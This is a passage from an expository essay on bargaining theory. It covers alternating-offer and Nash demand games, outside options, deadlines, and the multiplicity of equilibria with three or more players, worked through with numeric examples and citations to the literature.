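so the limit is the weighted Nash solution with weights 1/r₁ and 1/r₂. In the example these are 20 and 10.

The utilities in this formula describe attitudes to delay, and different functions can describe the same attitudes. For example, someone who values a slice x after t rounds at √x × δᵗ ranks slices of every size and date exactly as someone who values it at x × δ²ᵗ does. This player can be described as having a curved utility function or as being twice as impatient, and the predicted slice is the same. Binmore and colleagues note that with suitable functions, the limit is an ordinary Nash solution with equal weights.

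### Impatience, breakdown and walking away

If the players don't mind waiting but each refusal may end the talks, the limit is again a Nash solution. Osborne (2018) derives this in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides. Let p be the probability that a refusal ends the talks, and let b₁ and b₂ be the payoffs if it does. Each responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing at the risk of a breakdown, so the indifference conditions apply to gains over b₁ and b₂, with 1 − p as the common discount factor. As p falls to zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution with equal weights, where (b₁, b₂) is the disagreement point and the utilities measure attitudes to risk.

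Suppose player 1 would get 0.3 if the talks collapsed and player 2 would get nothing. If the players settle because the talks might collapse, player 1 gets 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. If the talks can't collapse and the players settle because they are impatient, to the same degree, player 1 never receives the 0.3 and each gets half.

Binmore and colleagues also give a formula for the mixed case. If the talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, player i's disagreement payoff is λbᵢ/(λ + rᵢ), which is what player i could expect from rejecting every offer until the talks collapsed. The weights are 1/(λ + rᵢ). When λ and both discount rates are 5%, player 1's disagreement payoff in the example is 0.15 and player 1's share is 0.575. A risk of collapse that both players face also makes the weights more equal. If the players' discount rates are 5% and 10%, and neither gets anything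 from a collapse, adding a 10% rate of collapse reduces the more patient player's share from 0.667 to 0.571.

An outside option is something a player can take instead of continuing to bargain. It sets a minimum for that player's share, so it matters only if it is worth more than the player expects from bargaining. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and player 2 may leave after refusing an offer. If leaving is worth 0.3, player 1 can ignore the threat, because player 2 expects 0.474 from staying. If leaving is worth 0.6, player 1 has to offer 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Using 0.3 and 0.6 as player 2's disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula would instead give player 2 shares of 0.65 and 0.8.

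Economists who model wage negotiations often set the disagreement point at what each side could get elsewhere. By this reasoning, they should instead set it at what the two sides receive during a strike, and treat the worker's other job offers as a floor on the worker's payoff. In Osborne's examples, two inventors who might lose everything if a rival beats them to the invention face a risk of breakdown, while a buyer who could go to another seller has an outside option.

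The floor principle depends on when a player can leave. In the game above, a player can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked found that if players can instead leave after the other side refuses their offer, as when a trader hangs up the telephone, there are several equilibria. In some, the responder believes the claim that an offer is final, and in others the responder doesn't. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

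### When there is a last round

Going first can be a disadvantage. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer keeps only 0.1, as in the three-player version. In a longer game, the first proposer gets 1 minus 0.9 times what the first proposer would get in a game one round shorter. Ingolf Ståhl studied such games by backward induction from the late 1960s, more than a decade before Rubinstein's article.

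| Number of rounds | First proposer's share (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.837 |
| 20 | 0.462 |
| 21 | 0.584 |
| No limit | 0.526 |

The first proposer does well when the number of rounds is odd, because that player makes the last offer too. The shares for two to five rounds are also the bounds in Shaked and Sutton's proof, since each step of the proof extends the analysis by one round.

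The last mover's power depends more on how much of the pie would be left at the deadline than on how far off the deadline is. With n rounds, the first proposer gets (1 − (−δ)ⁿ)/(1 + δ) of the pie, so this power fades only as δⁿ approaches zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first proposer in a 50-round game still gets only 0.198. With the deadline fixed at one year and discount rates of 5%, the first proposer's share approaches 0.024 as offers become more frequent if the other player makes the last offer, and 0.976 otherwise. The limit that leads to the Nash solution therefore requires talks that could go on long enough for delay to destroy most of the pie. A deadline gives one side this power only if everyone knows in advance who will make the last offer, which is often unclear in practice.

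Going first can be a disadvantage even without a deadline. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players publicly commit to a share before each round, and each commitment lasts for that round. If committing has a small cost that rises with the share, then as the number of rounds grows and the cost goes to zero, the first proposer's share approaches δ/(1 + δ) and the responder's approaches 1/(1 + δ), the reverse of the usual shares. The proposer gets only the value of waiting a round, because the gain from avoiding that delay goes to the responder.

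### Demands made at the same moment

In Nash's demand game, both players name their shares at the same time, so neither goes first. Nash chose among the game's many equilibria by "smoothing" it, making the players slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible.

With two players, a short argument shows why this leads to Nash's product. Player 1 chooses x₁ to maximise x₁P, where P is the probability that the demands succeed. Player 1 takes x₂ as given, so the same choice also maximises x₁x₂P. By the same reasoning, player 2 also maximises x₁x₂P. The demands that maximise this product are therefore an equilibrium, and they approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks. Binmore and colleagues sketch a proof that every other equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the same point.

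Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics in 1957 but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant." Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, raise a more specific objection. They let the two players' chances of success fall at different speeds and show that this selects a weighted Nash solution. If player 2's chance is always the square of player 1's, player 1 gets ⅔ of an ordinary pie. Smoothings of this kind can select any efficient division that gives both players something, so Duman and Trockel conclude that the equal-weight solution is no more stable than the others. They are right that the symmetry comes from Nash's assumption that both players have the same chance of success, but that assumption is natural when both are unsure about the size of the same pie and have the same information about it.

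Devices other than uncertainty about the pie also work. Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, suppose that when demands conflict, an arbitrator imposes one of them with a small probability, which falls as the demands move further apart. If the arbitrator is equally likely to favour each player, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as arbitration becomes rare. If the arbitrator favours player 1 with probability 0.6, it approaches the generalized Nash solution with weights 0.6 and 0.4. In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness increases the risk of breakdown. The player with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, which leads to an even split. The split is still exactly even if a breakdown only delays agreement, whereas the alternating-offers game gives the first proposer slightly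 more than half.

An older approach adds a second stage in which players with incompatible demands decide whether to give way. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7. Each would get 0.3 more by holding out successfully than by accepting the other's terms. If neither gives way, player 1 loses the 0.3 it was offered and player 2 loses 0.4. Frederik Zeuthen argued in 1930 that the player with more to lose relative to the possible gain will concede, which here is player 2. Harsanyi showed that under this rule the proposal with the larger Nash product always prevails, so both players do best to demand the Nash solution from the start. But the concession stage has three equilibria, and Zeuthen's rule is an extra assumption that selects one of them.

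Nash's full model also let the players choose the disagreement point. Before making their demands, they commit to threats that they will carry out if the demands conflict. With an ordinary pie, player 1's share is half of 1 + d₁ − d₂, so a threat that would lower d₁ by 0.1 and d₂ by 0.3 raises player 1's share by 0.1. After a failure, however, both players might prefer not to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's smoothing argument a formal basis and extend it to a game with an infinite horizon, in which enforcing threats is much less of a problem. According to Anbarci and colleagues, all the stationary equilibria of that game approach the Nash solution with equal weights, whatever the players' time preferences. More patient players get a larger share when players take turns making offers,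 but patience makes no difference when they make demands simultaneously in this way.

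## Why a third player breaks the unique prediction

Shaked and Sutton's two-player proof gives the proposer a minimum share, because a responder with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts any offer above 0.9 of the pie. If a second responder also has a veto, the same reasoning would require the proposer to offer each of them 0.9, and the pie isn't big enough. The proof therefore can't set a minimum for the proposer's share, and if the players are patient, there is no minimum above zero.

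Shaked found that when three players take turns proposing and δ is at least ½, every division of the pie, even one that gives a single player everything, is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, notes that Shaked never published the example and credits the first proof to Herrero, who wrote a doctoral thesis on bargaining in 1985. The example became widely known through John Sutton's 1986 survey and the textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein.

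### Rewarding whoever refuses

Player 1 proposes a division, and players 2 and 3 reply in turn. If both accept, it takes effect. If either refuses, player 2 proposes in the next round. After further refusals, player 3 proposes, then player 1 again. The players have the same discount factor and care only about their own shares.

Suppose δ is 0.9. In one extreme equilibrium, player 1 opens by offering the whole pie to player 3. The players' strategies depend on a division that everybody expects, which is (0, 0, 1) at the start. Whoever has the turn proposes the expected division, and a responder accepts any offer that is at least δ times their share of it. If a proposer asks for more than their expected share, the expected division changes before anyone replies. The new expected division gives the whole pie to a responder who would get less than half under that proposal, or to the lower-numbered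 responder if both would.

| Player 1 proposes | New expected division | Who refuses | Offer refused | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0, 1, 0) | Player 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) | (0, 1, 0) | Player 2 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| (0.02, 0.60, 0.38) | (0, 0, 1) | Player 3 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

In the top row, player 1 gains nothing by offering player 2 only 0.30, because player 2 refuses and then proposes (0, 1, 0). Players 1 and 3 accept, because if they refused, everyone would keep expecting the same division and they would still get nothing.

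Offering the other players more doesn't help, because if player 1 keeps any of the pie, at least one of them must get less than half. Refusing is worth δ to that player, so the construction needs δ to be at least ½.

In the bottom row, player 3 refuses, but player 2 makes the next proposal and has to give the whole pie to player 3. If player 2 asked for any share, that would be another greedy proposal, and the expected division would change to reward someone else. Players therefore carry out punishments to avoid being punished themselves.

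The same plan works for any other starting division, such as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) or (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A proposer who asks for too much ends up with nothing, and a responder who refuses the expected division gets the same share a round later. Subgame perfection can't rule out these threats because, unlike the stubborn demands in the two-player game, they are in the interest of whoever has to carry them out.

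With only two players, promising the whole pie to a responder who refuses cannot support every division. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the players expect the division (0, 1), but player 1 instead offers 0.95 to player 2. Refusing is worth at most 0.9, so player 2 accepts whatever the two of them expected before. With two responders, player 1 has to divide the offer between them, and the whole pie can be promised to whichever responder was offered less. In a game with n players, one of the n − 1 responders to a greedy proposal must get less than 1/(n − 1), so a discount factor of at least 1/(n − 1) is enough to make that responder refuse. This threshold is ½ for three players and 0.1 for eleven. For two players it is 1, which would mean no discounting.

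### How far the problem extends

The unique prediction can also fail without a rotating order of proposers. Ray gives a similar construction for a game in which the first player to refuse makes the next proposal, and adds that the punishments can support wasteful outcomes as well.

Hans Haller showed in 1986 that if the responders reply simultaneously, even very impatient players can end up with any division. In his equilibrium, both responders refuse every unexpected proposal, and the next proposer then takes the whole pie. Each refuses because the other is refusing, as in the one-round ultimatum game with simultaneous replies. This coordination failure can't occur when the responders reply in turn, and player 1 can then secure 1 − 2δ by offering each of them slightly more than δ. If the discount factor δ is 0.4, player 1 gets at least 0.2.

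Carvalho uses the same idea to construct equilibria in which the players agree on any division in any round. With a discount factor of 0.9, they could reject every proposal for 19 rounds and then split the pie equally, when it is worth only 0.135 of its initial value. They might also never agree. If each player always asks for the whole pie and accepts nothing less, no proposal can satisfy both responders, and no player can bring about an agreement by changing only their own strategy.

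Shaked's result covers most cases of interest, because a discount factor below ½ would mean that one round of delay destroys more than half the value of the pie, and few negotiations are like that. Faster offers do not make the problem easier, although they remove the first-mover advantage when there are two players. In the rotating game, if players may respond to past play in any way, game theory does not predict who gets what.

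Theorists have responded either by restricting how players may use the past or by changing the rules of the negotiation.

### Assuming that the past doesn't matter

Shaked's equilibrium isn't stationary, because player 2's proposals depend on what others proposed earlier. Herrero showed that the rotating game has only one stationary equilibrium. Its shares are in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², so they are almost equal when rounds are short.

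Binmore and colleagues objected, in the two-player case, that stationarity restricts beliefs as well as behaviour. The objection is stronger with three players, because the outcome of Shaked's game depends on whether a greedy proposal changes what players expect to happen next. Stationarity assumes that it doesn't, so it can't explain why the outcome is unique.

One defence is that people prefer simple strategies. The obvious measure of simplicity is the number of situations a strategy has to distinguish, but Okbay (2012) points out in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* that this doesn't help, because Shaked's players only need to keep track of four expected divisions.

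Kalyan Chatterjee and Hamid Sabourian proposed a finer measure of complexity in 2000. They count a strategy that sometimes uses information from earlier rounds as more complex than an otherwise identical one that uses only the current round. According to Okbay, preferring simpler strategies in this sense rules out some Nash equilibria but still leaves more than one. This is because an empty threat can be very simple. Suppose every player always proposes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and always refuses anything less than their share of it. Nobody has to remember anything, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

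Chatterjee and Sabourian reach the stationary equilibrium if players dislike complexity and also make occasional mistakes, as Ambrus and Lu (2010) report in *A continuous-time model of multilateral bargaining*. Any offer might then turn up by accident, so a player who stubbornly refuses good ones will sometimes end up worse off. This is an argument for stationarity, but it needs both assumptions.

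Okbay instead limits players' memory, so they can respond to the current offer and everything that happened in the previous round, but not to anything earlier or to the date. Okbay proves that the rotating game then has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, which is the stationary one. The restriction applies to the equilibrium strategies, which must still be best replies when players can deviate to strategies with longer memory.

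One round of memory isn't enough to sustain Shaked's punishments. Suppose it is player 3's turn to propose, and in the previous round player 2 asked for the whole pie and player 1 refused. If player 2 was collecting a reward for refusing an earlier greedy offer, player 3 should still offer player 2 the whole pie. But if player 2 was being greedy, player 3 should offer it to player 1. To tell these cases apart, player 3 would have to remember the round before that one.

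It is surprising that limiting players to so short a memory has so much effect, because in repeated games, where people play the same game many times, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian found that one-period memory can support almost any reasonable outcome if each player has a rich enough set of actions. Players can record the past in small variations of their current actions. Okbay's theorem rules this out for the rotating game. But it's hard to believe that negotiators forget a greedy demand after two rounds, so the theorem is better evidence that the extra equilibria need long memory than that real people would avoid them.

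Ken Binmore considered a different restriction, that players' expectations about the future are continuous, so a small change in an offer can't cause a large change in what they expect. This also leaves only the stationary shares. In Shaked's equilibrium, a proposer who asks for one cent too much can move the whole pie from one person to another. Continuity excludes that without requiring players to ignore past play, so it is easier to accept than stationarity. But people sometimes treat a small breach of an agreement as serious, and continuity excludes this too.

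If the rotating game has a known last round, backward induction gives a unique outcome, however far away that round is. As the number of rounds grows, the shares approach 1 : δ : δ². In the last round the proposer takes everything, whatever the others did before, which determines the outcome of each earlier round in turn and rules out the punishments.

Ambrus and Lu prove a similar result for a model in which chances to propose arrive at random times before a deadline. Suppose each of three players gets a chance once a month on average and discounts at 5% a year. With one month left, the proposer takes 0.367 and the others get 0.316 each. With a year left, the figures are 0.334 and 0.333. As the deadline moves further away, the players' payoffs approach those of the stationary equilibrium. But without a deadline, any division can again be an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient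 enough.

I find this the most convincing defence of stationarity because it lets players respond to the past in any way. It still assumes that everyone knows when the talks will end and reasons back from that point.

### Leaving with a share

*Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano, 1996) keeps subgame perfection but changes the rules. One player proposes a share for everyone, and the others reply simultaneously. Those who accept take their shares and leave. Those who refuse keep bargaining with the proposer over what is left, and one of the refusers makes the next proposal. The proposer represents the players who have left, so nobody can reopen their shares.

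With a discount factor of 0.9, player 2 refuses the proposal (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) in Shaked's game because everyone now expects player 2 to get the whole pie. Under the new rules, player 3 would rather take 0.49 and leave than stay and get nothing, which leaves 0.51 for players 1 and 2. If player 2 refuses, player 2 proposes next in a two-player game over that 0.51 and gets 0.268, which is worth 0.242 today. So player 2 accepts 0.49 too.

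The other two players could both refuse only if each expected at least 0.49 in today's terms, or 0.98 between them, but next round's pie is worth only 0.9 today. By the same reasoning, player 1 can keep nearly 0.1 by offering each of them slightly more than 0.45. The proposer's share therefore has a minimum, as it does with two players.

With the option to leave, the subgame perfect equilibrium is unique for any number of players, without any assumption about memory. According to Serrano, this is because the option makes it impossible to punish a player for accepting. It also allows a proof by induction, because the players who remain after others leave are in a smaller game of the same kind. The proof can start from Rubinstein's result for two players and add players one at a time.

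The equilibrium shares follow from the two-player formula. Let m be the share that the proposer offers each of the other n − 1 players. If one of them refuses and the rest accept, the refuser and the original proposer have 1 − (n − 2)m left to divide. The refuser proposes next and gets 1/(1 + δ) of this, one round later. The proposer offers just enough to make the refuser indifferent:

m = δ(1 − (n − 2)m) / (1 + δ).

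Solving for m gives

m = δ / (1 + (n − 1)δ),

and the proposer keeps 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ). With three players and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and the others get 0.321 each. With a discount factor of 0.99, these shares are 0.336 and 0.332. Ray obtains the same formula for the stationary equilibrium of the unanimity game in which the first to refuse proposes next. Players who can leave with a share therefore reach the division that stationary players would reach without that option, which is some support for using the stationary equilibrium as a shortcut.

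### The link to the Nash solution

In this equilibrium, the proposer and any one responder divide their combined share exactly as they would in the two-player game, even when the players have different utility functions. As the rounds get shorter, the two-player division approaches the Nash solution, so in the limit the proposer and each responder divide their combined share according to the Nash solution.

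In the earlier example, players 1 and 2 have utilities equal to their slices, and player 3's utility is the square root of its slice. Here the utilities describe attitudes to delay. If player 1 proposes, the equilibrium divisions are as follows.

| Discount factor | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.183 |
| 0.99 | 0.403 | 0.399 | 0.198 |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

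The limit is the Nash solution, which meets Lensberg's stability condition that the remaining players don't want to renegotiate after others have taken their shares and left.

Serrano reports that this condition, which he calls consistency, inspired the exit rule, and he cites this as an example of how the axiomatic approach can help design strategic models. In the axiomatic theory, the departure of some players is a thought experiment for testing a solution, and Krishna and Serrano turned that departure into a move in the game.

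### Bargaining in pairs

Other procedures replace the general meeting with a series of two-person meetings. In a game by Suchan Chae and Jeong-Ae Yang, based on earlier work by Byoung Jun, the proposer meets the responders one at a time. According to Kaptein's *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol*, a player who accepts in these games leaves the table only temporarily, until the remaining meetings have also produced agreements.

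*Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003) models bargaining among n players as n − 1 two-player sessions. In each session, the two players alternate offers as in Rubinstein's game. When they agree, one leaves with a share, and the other takes the rest of the pie into a session with the next player. The subgame perfect equilibrium is unique, and its outcome approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1.

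The rule about who leaves affects the division, and a fixed order of departure can produce a unique outcome that is far from the equal split. Suppose that three players are very patient, that players 1 and 2 bargain first, and that whoever accepts an offer leaves. If the player who leaves gets x, the one who stays splits the remainder equally with player 3 and gets (1 − x)/2. Either of players 1 and 2 can refuse an offer and take the other role in the next round, so the two roles must be worth the same, and x is ⅓. But if player 1 always had to be the one who leaves, player 1 would get x and player 2 would get (1 − x)/2. The Nash product of these shares is largest when x is ½, so the division would be (½, ¼, ¼).

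Theorists have tried many other changes to the rules. Okbay lists, for example, Haller and Holden, who make it costly to refuse an offer, and Yang, who has the proposer name only the last responder's share. It isn't difficult to find a game with a unique equilibrium, but it is harder to tell whether people negotiate that way.

### What an early exit requires

All bargaining models assume that someone enforces the final agreement. Serrano argues that this holds for both cooperative and noncooperative theory. The exit game also requires someone to guarantee the shares of players who have left while the others are still bargaining. If player 3 leaves with 0.32 and the others later claim that they can't agree, player 3 must still be able to keep the 0.32.

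Paying players as soon as they accept is easiest when the pie already exists, as when heirs divide a sum of money, and harder when the players can only produce the pie together. Maurya's *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"* shows that Krishna and Serrano's analysis, which they claimed covered both cases, fails if the surplus appears only after everyone has agreed. Players who accept early are then paid only when the last person signs, so accepting no longer protects them from delays that others cause. Maurya's examples are a company negotiating with several unions and a developer who needs to buy several adjoining plots of land. The developer could borrow money to pay the first owners at once, but would bear the loss if the last owner refused to sell.

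Uniqueness also requires the terms of the early deals to be public. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) study a version in which players can leave but each responder learns only their own share, and they again find several equilibrium outcomes. Their earlier paper on secret offers, *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information* (Baliga and Serrano, 1995), finds a unique agreement when delay greatly reduces the value of an agreement and many when it reduces it only slightly. Responders in their model are optimistic after an unexpected offer. Because they can't see what the others have been offered, a responder who is offered less than expected can suppose that refusing will bring a larger share. If each responder refuses any cut in their own share for this reason, the proposer can't change the division.

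Exit also weakens the veto. In Shaked's game, each player can block the entire division, including the shares of players who are happy with it, whereas in the exit game a player can refuse only their own share. Some countries negotiate treaties on the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. They have chosen to keep the stronger veto, so the exit game doesn't describe their talks, and predicting the outcome still requires an assumption about how the negotiators respond to past offers.

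## Taking turns or drawing lots when everyone must agree

Under stationarity, the game in which each player can veto the whole division has a solution for almost any rule about who proposes. The two most common rules in the literature are the rotating order of Shaked's game and a random proposer rule, under which a lottery picks the proposer at the start of each round.

In either game the players accept the first proposal, so nobody else makes one. The later turns still affect the division because they determine what a responder could get by refusing.

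### The shares under each rule

Suppose three players divide a pie, care only about their own slices and have the same discount factor δ. They propose in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on. Every proposer faces the same game, so let s be the share that any proposer keeps.

If player 2 refuses player 1's offer, player 2 proposes next and keeps s, which is worth δs today. If player 3 refuses, player 2 is still the next proposer, and will offer player 3 just enough to stop player 3 from waiting one more round. That offer is δs, and it is worth δ²s today. Player 1 offers exactly these amounts and keeps the rest, so

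s + δs + δ²s = 1.

With n players the sum has n terms, which gives

s = (1 − δ) / (1 − δⁿ).

Each later player in the queue gets δ times the share of the player just before them.

Now suppose a fair lottery picks each proposer. Before a draw, the players are in the same position and about to share the whole pie, so each expects 1/n. A responder who refuses goes into a new draw one round later, which is worth δ/n today. The proposer therefore offers δ/n to each of the others and keeps 1 − (n − 1)δ/n.

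| Discount factor | Rotation: proposer | Rotation: next in line | Rotation: last in line | Lottery: proposer | Lottery: each responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.330 |

Under rotation, the two responders get different shares because player 2 is one round away from proposing and player 3 is two rounds away. Under the lottery there is no fixed order, so the responders get equal shares. When a round's delay shrinks the pie by only 1%, all the shares are close to a third under either rule.

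### Why a random proposer gets more

Under both rules, as with two players, the proposer keeps the 1 − δ of the pie that a delay would waste. So with a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1 more than their continuation value.

The two rules give the proposer different continuation values. Under rotation, a proposer whose offer fails goes to the back of the queue and would get 0.299 in the next round, which is worth 0.269 today. Under the lottery, that proposer has a one-in-three chance of proposing again in the next round and an expected share of a third, worth 0.3 today. Adding the 0.1 gives the proposer 0.369 under rotation and 0.4 under the lottery.

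The same accounting works for every later round. If players kept refusing, the first refusal would destroy 0.1 of the pie, the second 0.09, the third 0.081 and so on, until nothing was left. A player's equilibrium share is the sum of the losses from the rounds in which that player would propose. Under rotation, player 1 would propose in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, and so gets 0.1 + 0.073 + 0.053 + … = 0.369. Under the lottery, the first proposer gets the first 0.1 for certain and, on average, a third of the remaining 0.9.

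As with two players, someone who can refuse proposals but never make one gets nothing.

In a larger group, a player's place in the queue matters more. With ten players and a discount factor of 0.9, rotation gives the proposer 0.154 and the last player in line 0.059, while the lottery gives the proposer 0.19 and everyone else 0.09. The proposer and the players who would be near the back of the rotation therefore do better under the lottery.

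The lottery need not be fair. If player i wins each draw with probability pᵢ, player i's expected share before the draw is pᵢ, however patient the players are. Patience affects only how much the shares depend on who wins the current draw. Suppose player 1 has a probability of ½ and the others ¼ each. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 gets 0.55 after winning the draw and 0.45 after losing it. With a discount factor of 0.5, these shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which also average ½.

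If the players also differ in patience, their expected shares are proportional to pᵢ/(1 − δᵢ). As the rounds get shorter, the shares approach proportionality to pᵢ/rᵢ, where rᵢ is player i's annual discount rate. A player with half the others' discount rate therefore gets the same share as one who is as patient as the others but proposes twice as often.

### Rules between a queue and a lottery

Many real procedures are neither a strict rotation nor a fresh draw each time. For example, someone who has just spoken may be more likely to keep the floor, or one member may get it back after every interruption. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, analyse all rules under which the chance of proposing next depends only on who is proposing now, known as Markov chains. These include rotation, where the current proposer determines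 the next one, and lotteries, where the current proposer has no effect on who comes next.

In their model, a refusal ends the talks with probability 1 − δ, in which case everyone gets nothing. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

Suppose that player 1, after proposing, proposes again with probability 0.6, and that player 1 also follows either of the others with probability 0.4. The remaining probability is always split equally between players 2 and 3. To find out how often player 1 would propose in a very long negotiation, let f be that fraction of rounds. Player 1 proposes in a given round either after having proposed in the last one or after somebody else did, so

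f = 0.6f + 0.4(1 − f),

and f is ½. Players 2 and 3 would each propose a quarter of the time.

When δ is 0.9, player 1 gets 0.561 by proposing first, and the others split the rest equally. If player 2 proposes first, the division is (0.439, 0.330, 0.230). When δ is 0.99, player 1 gets 0.506 by proposing first and 0.494 otherwise. As δ approaches 1, the division approaches (½, ¼, ¼), whoever proposes first.

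This follows from the accounting by rounds. When each refusal shrinks the pie only slightly, a player's share depends on how often that player would lead over many rounds, so who leads the first few makes little difference.

### Reaching the Nash solution

So far each player's utility has been the size of their slice. The connection with Nash's product appears when the players' utilities differ. In the earlier example where player 3's utility is the square root of the slice, the Nash solution is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). Under a rotating order with a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium proposals are as follows.

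| Who proposes | Player 1's slice | Player 2's slice | Player 3's slice | Product of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.160 | 0.0705 |
| Player 2 | 0.352 | 0.450 | 0.198 | 0.0705 |
| Player 3 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.244 | 0.0705 |
| Nash solution | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.0716 |

In each of the three proposals, the proposer gets their best utility across all three, the next player in line gets δ times their own best, and the last gets δ² times theirs. The product of the players' utilities is therefore the same in every proposal, at δ³ times the product of their best utilities.

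In Rubinstein's two-player game, a constant product is enough to make the proposals converge on the Nash point. With three players, the points with the same product form a closed curve around the Nash point. The three proposals come together as the rounds get shorter, but in principle they could do so on a large curve, far from the Nash point.

Kultti and Vartiainen (2009), in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, rule this out with a geometric argument. If one plots the logarithms of the utilities, the three proposals form a triangle. Shorter rounds shrink the triangle without changing its shape. A tiny piece of a large smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a triangle of that shape cannot fit on it. The curve must therefore shrink to the Nash point. The argument applies to every stationary equilibrium, even if there are several. With a discount factor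 of 0.99, player 1's proposal in the example is already (0.403, 0.401, 0.196).

Earlier proofs covered a single pie. Kultti and Vartiainen allow any convex set of utilities with a smooth frontier, which includes negotiations over several goods at once and cases where one player cares about what another receives.

Britz and colleagues extend the result to every Markov rule under which each player has some chance of eventually proposing, whoever is proposing now. As the risk of breakdown disappears, every proposal approaches the weighted Nash solution, where each player's weight is how often that player proposes in the long run. The weights are equal for a rotating order or a fair lottery. Others, including Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 1996, had already proved the result for lotteries.

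Their proof uses a good deal of linear algebra, but the weights can be explained more simply. Close to the limit, all the proposals lie near one point, and a small piece of a smooth frontier is nearly flat. On a flat frontier the players can trade utility at fixed rates, so they are in effect dividing a pie. With utilities measured at those rates, the accounting by rounds applies, and each player's share of the total must equal that player's frequency of proposing. At the Nash division in the example, one more unit of utility takes 1 unit of pie for players 1 and 2 and 0.894 for player 3. Their utilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.447, so each player's utility is worth 0.4 units of pie at these rates. This equality is also the condition for the largest product of utilities.

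In the chain with frequencies ½, ¼ and ¼, the weighted solution of the same problem is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). Player 1 gets more than under equal weights because they propose more often, and player 3 gets half as much as player 2 because of the curved utility function. Since the shape of the frontier does not affect the weights and the rule for choosing proposers does not affect the frontier, one can study a negotiation in two steps, first working out how often each party would propose and then applying the Nash formula.

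### Faster offers, or a faster change of proposer?

These theorems hold the probabilities for each round fixed while the rounds get shorter. If player 1 remains the proposer with probability 0.6 in every round, then moving from monthly to daily offers makes the proposer change about thirty times as often. This is reasonable when each refusal gives someone else a chance to propose, but less reasonable when a chair holds office for a year and can make any number of proposals.

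Houba (2005) works out this case for two players in *Stochastic Orders of Proposing Players in Bargaining*. As rounds get shorter, the chance that the proposer loses the right to propose in any one round also shrinks. The outcome still converges, but the proposer keeps an advantage in the limit.

The accounting by rounds gives the size of this advantage when three players share a pie, discount at 5% a year and exchange offers daily. The chair makes all the proposals, and when the chair changes, the other two players are equally likely to take over. If a chair lasts a month on average, the current chair gets about 0.335 of the pie. This share rises to about 0.355 if a chair lasts a year on average, and to 0.5 if it lasts ten years. Hourly offers would barely change these figures, because the advantage depends on how long the others expect to wait for the chair.

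Rotating the chair in a fixed order has a similar effect. If the chair passes to the next player every year, a player who has just taken over gets 0.350, the same as the first proposer would get if the players made only one offer a year.

Houba goes further and argues that only limits of this second type make sense. At any instant, a player either is the proposer or is not, so the chance of a change within an instant must be zero. He regards the usual limits, in which the proposer can change infinitely fast, as purely mathematical results. This seems too strict, since theorists use the limit to approximate negotiations with short rounds, and rounds of length zero need not be possible for that. But his distinction matters in practice, because frequent offers justify ignoring the order of proposals only if the right to propose also changes hands quickly.

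### A frontier with a corner

Both limit theorems require a smooth frontier. Kultti and Vartiainen give an example without one, similar to the problem on which the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula failed. Players 1 and 2 divide a pie, and player 3 receives a benefit of up to 1 that takes nothing away from the others. Player 3 might be an agent who earns a fixed fee once two clients settle, and who must sign the agreement and take a turn proposing it. The Nash solution is (½, ½, 1), but under the rotating order 1, 2, 3, the equilibrium approaches (⅓, ⅔, 1).

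Player 3 has nothing to bargain for, but player 3's turn still takes up a round. If player 2 refuses an offer from player 1, player 2 proposes in the next round. If player 1 refuses an offer from player 2, player 3 proposes next. Player 3 has no reason to offer player 1 more than it takes to stop a refusal, so player 1 is in effect waiting two rounds for another turn. Let a be what player 1 keeps as proposer and b what player 2 keeps. Then

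1 − a = δb and 1 − b = δ²a.

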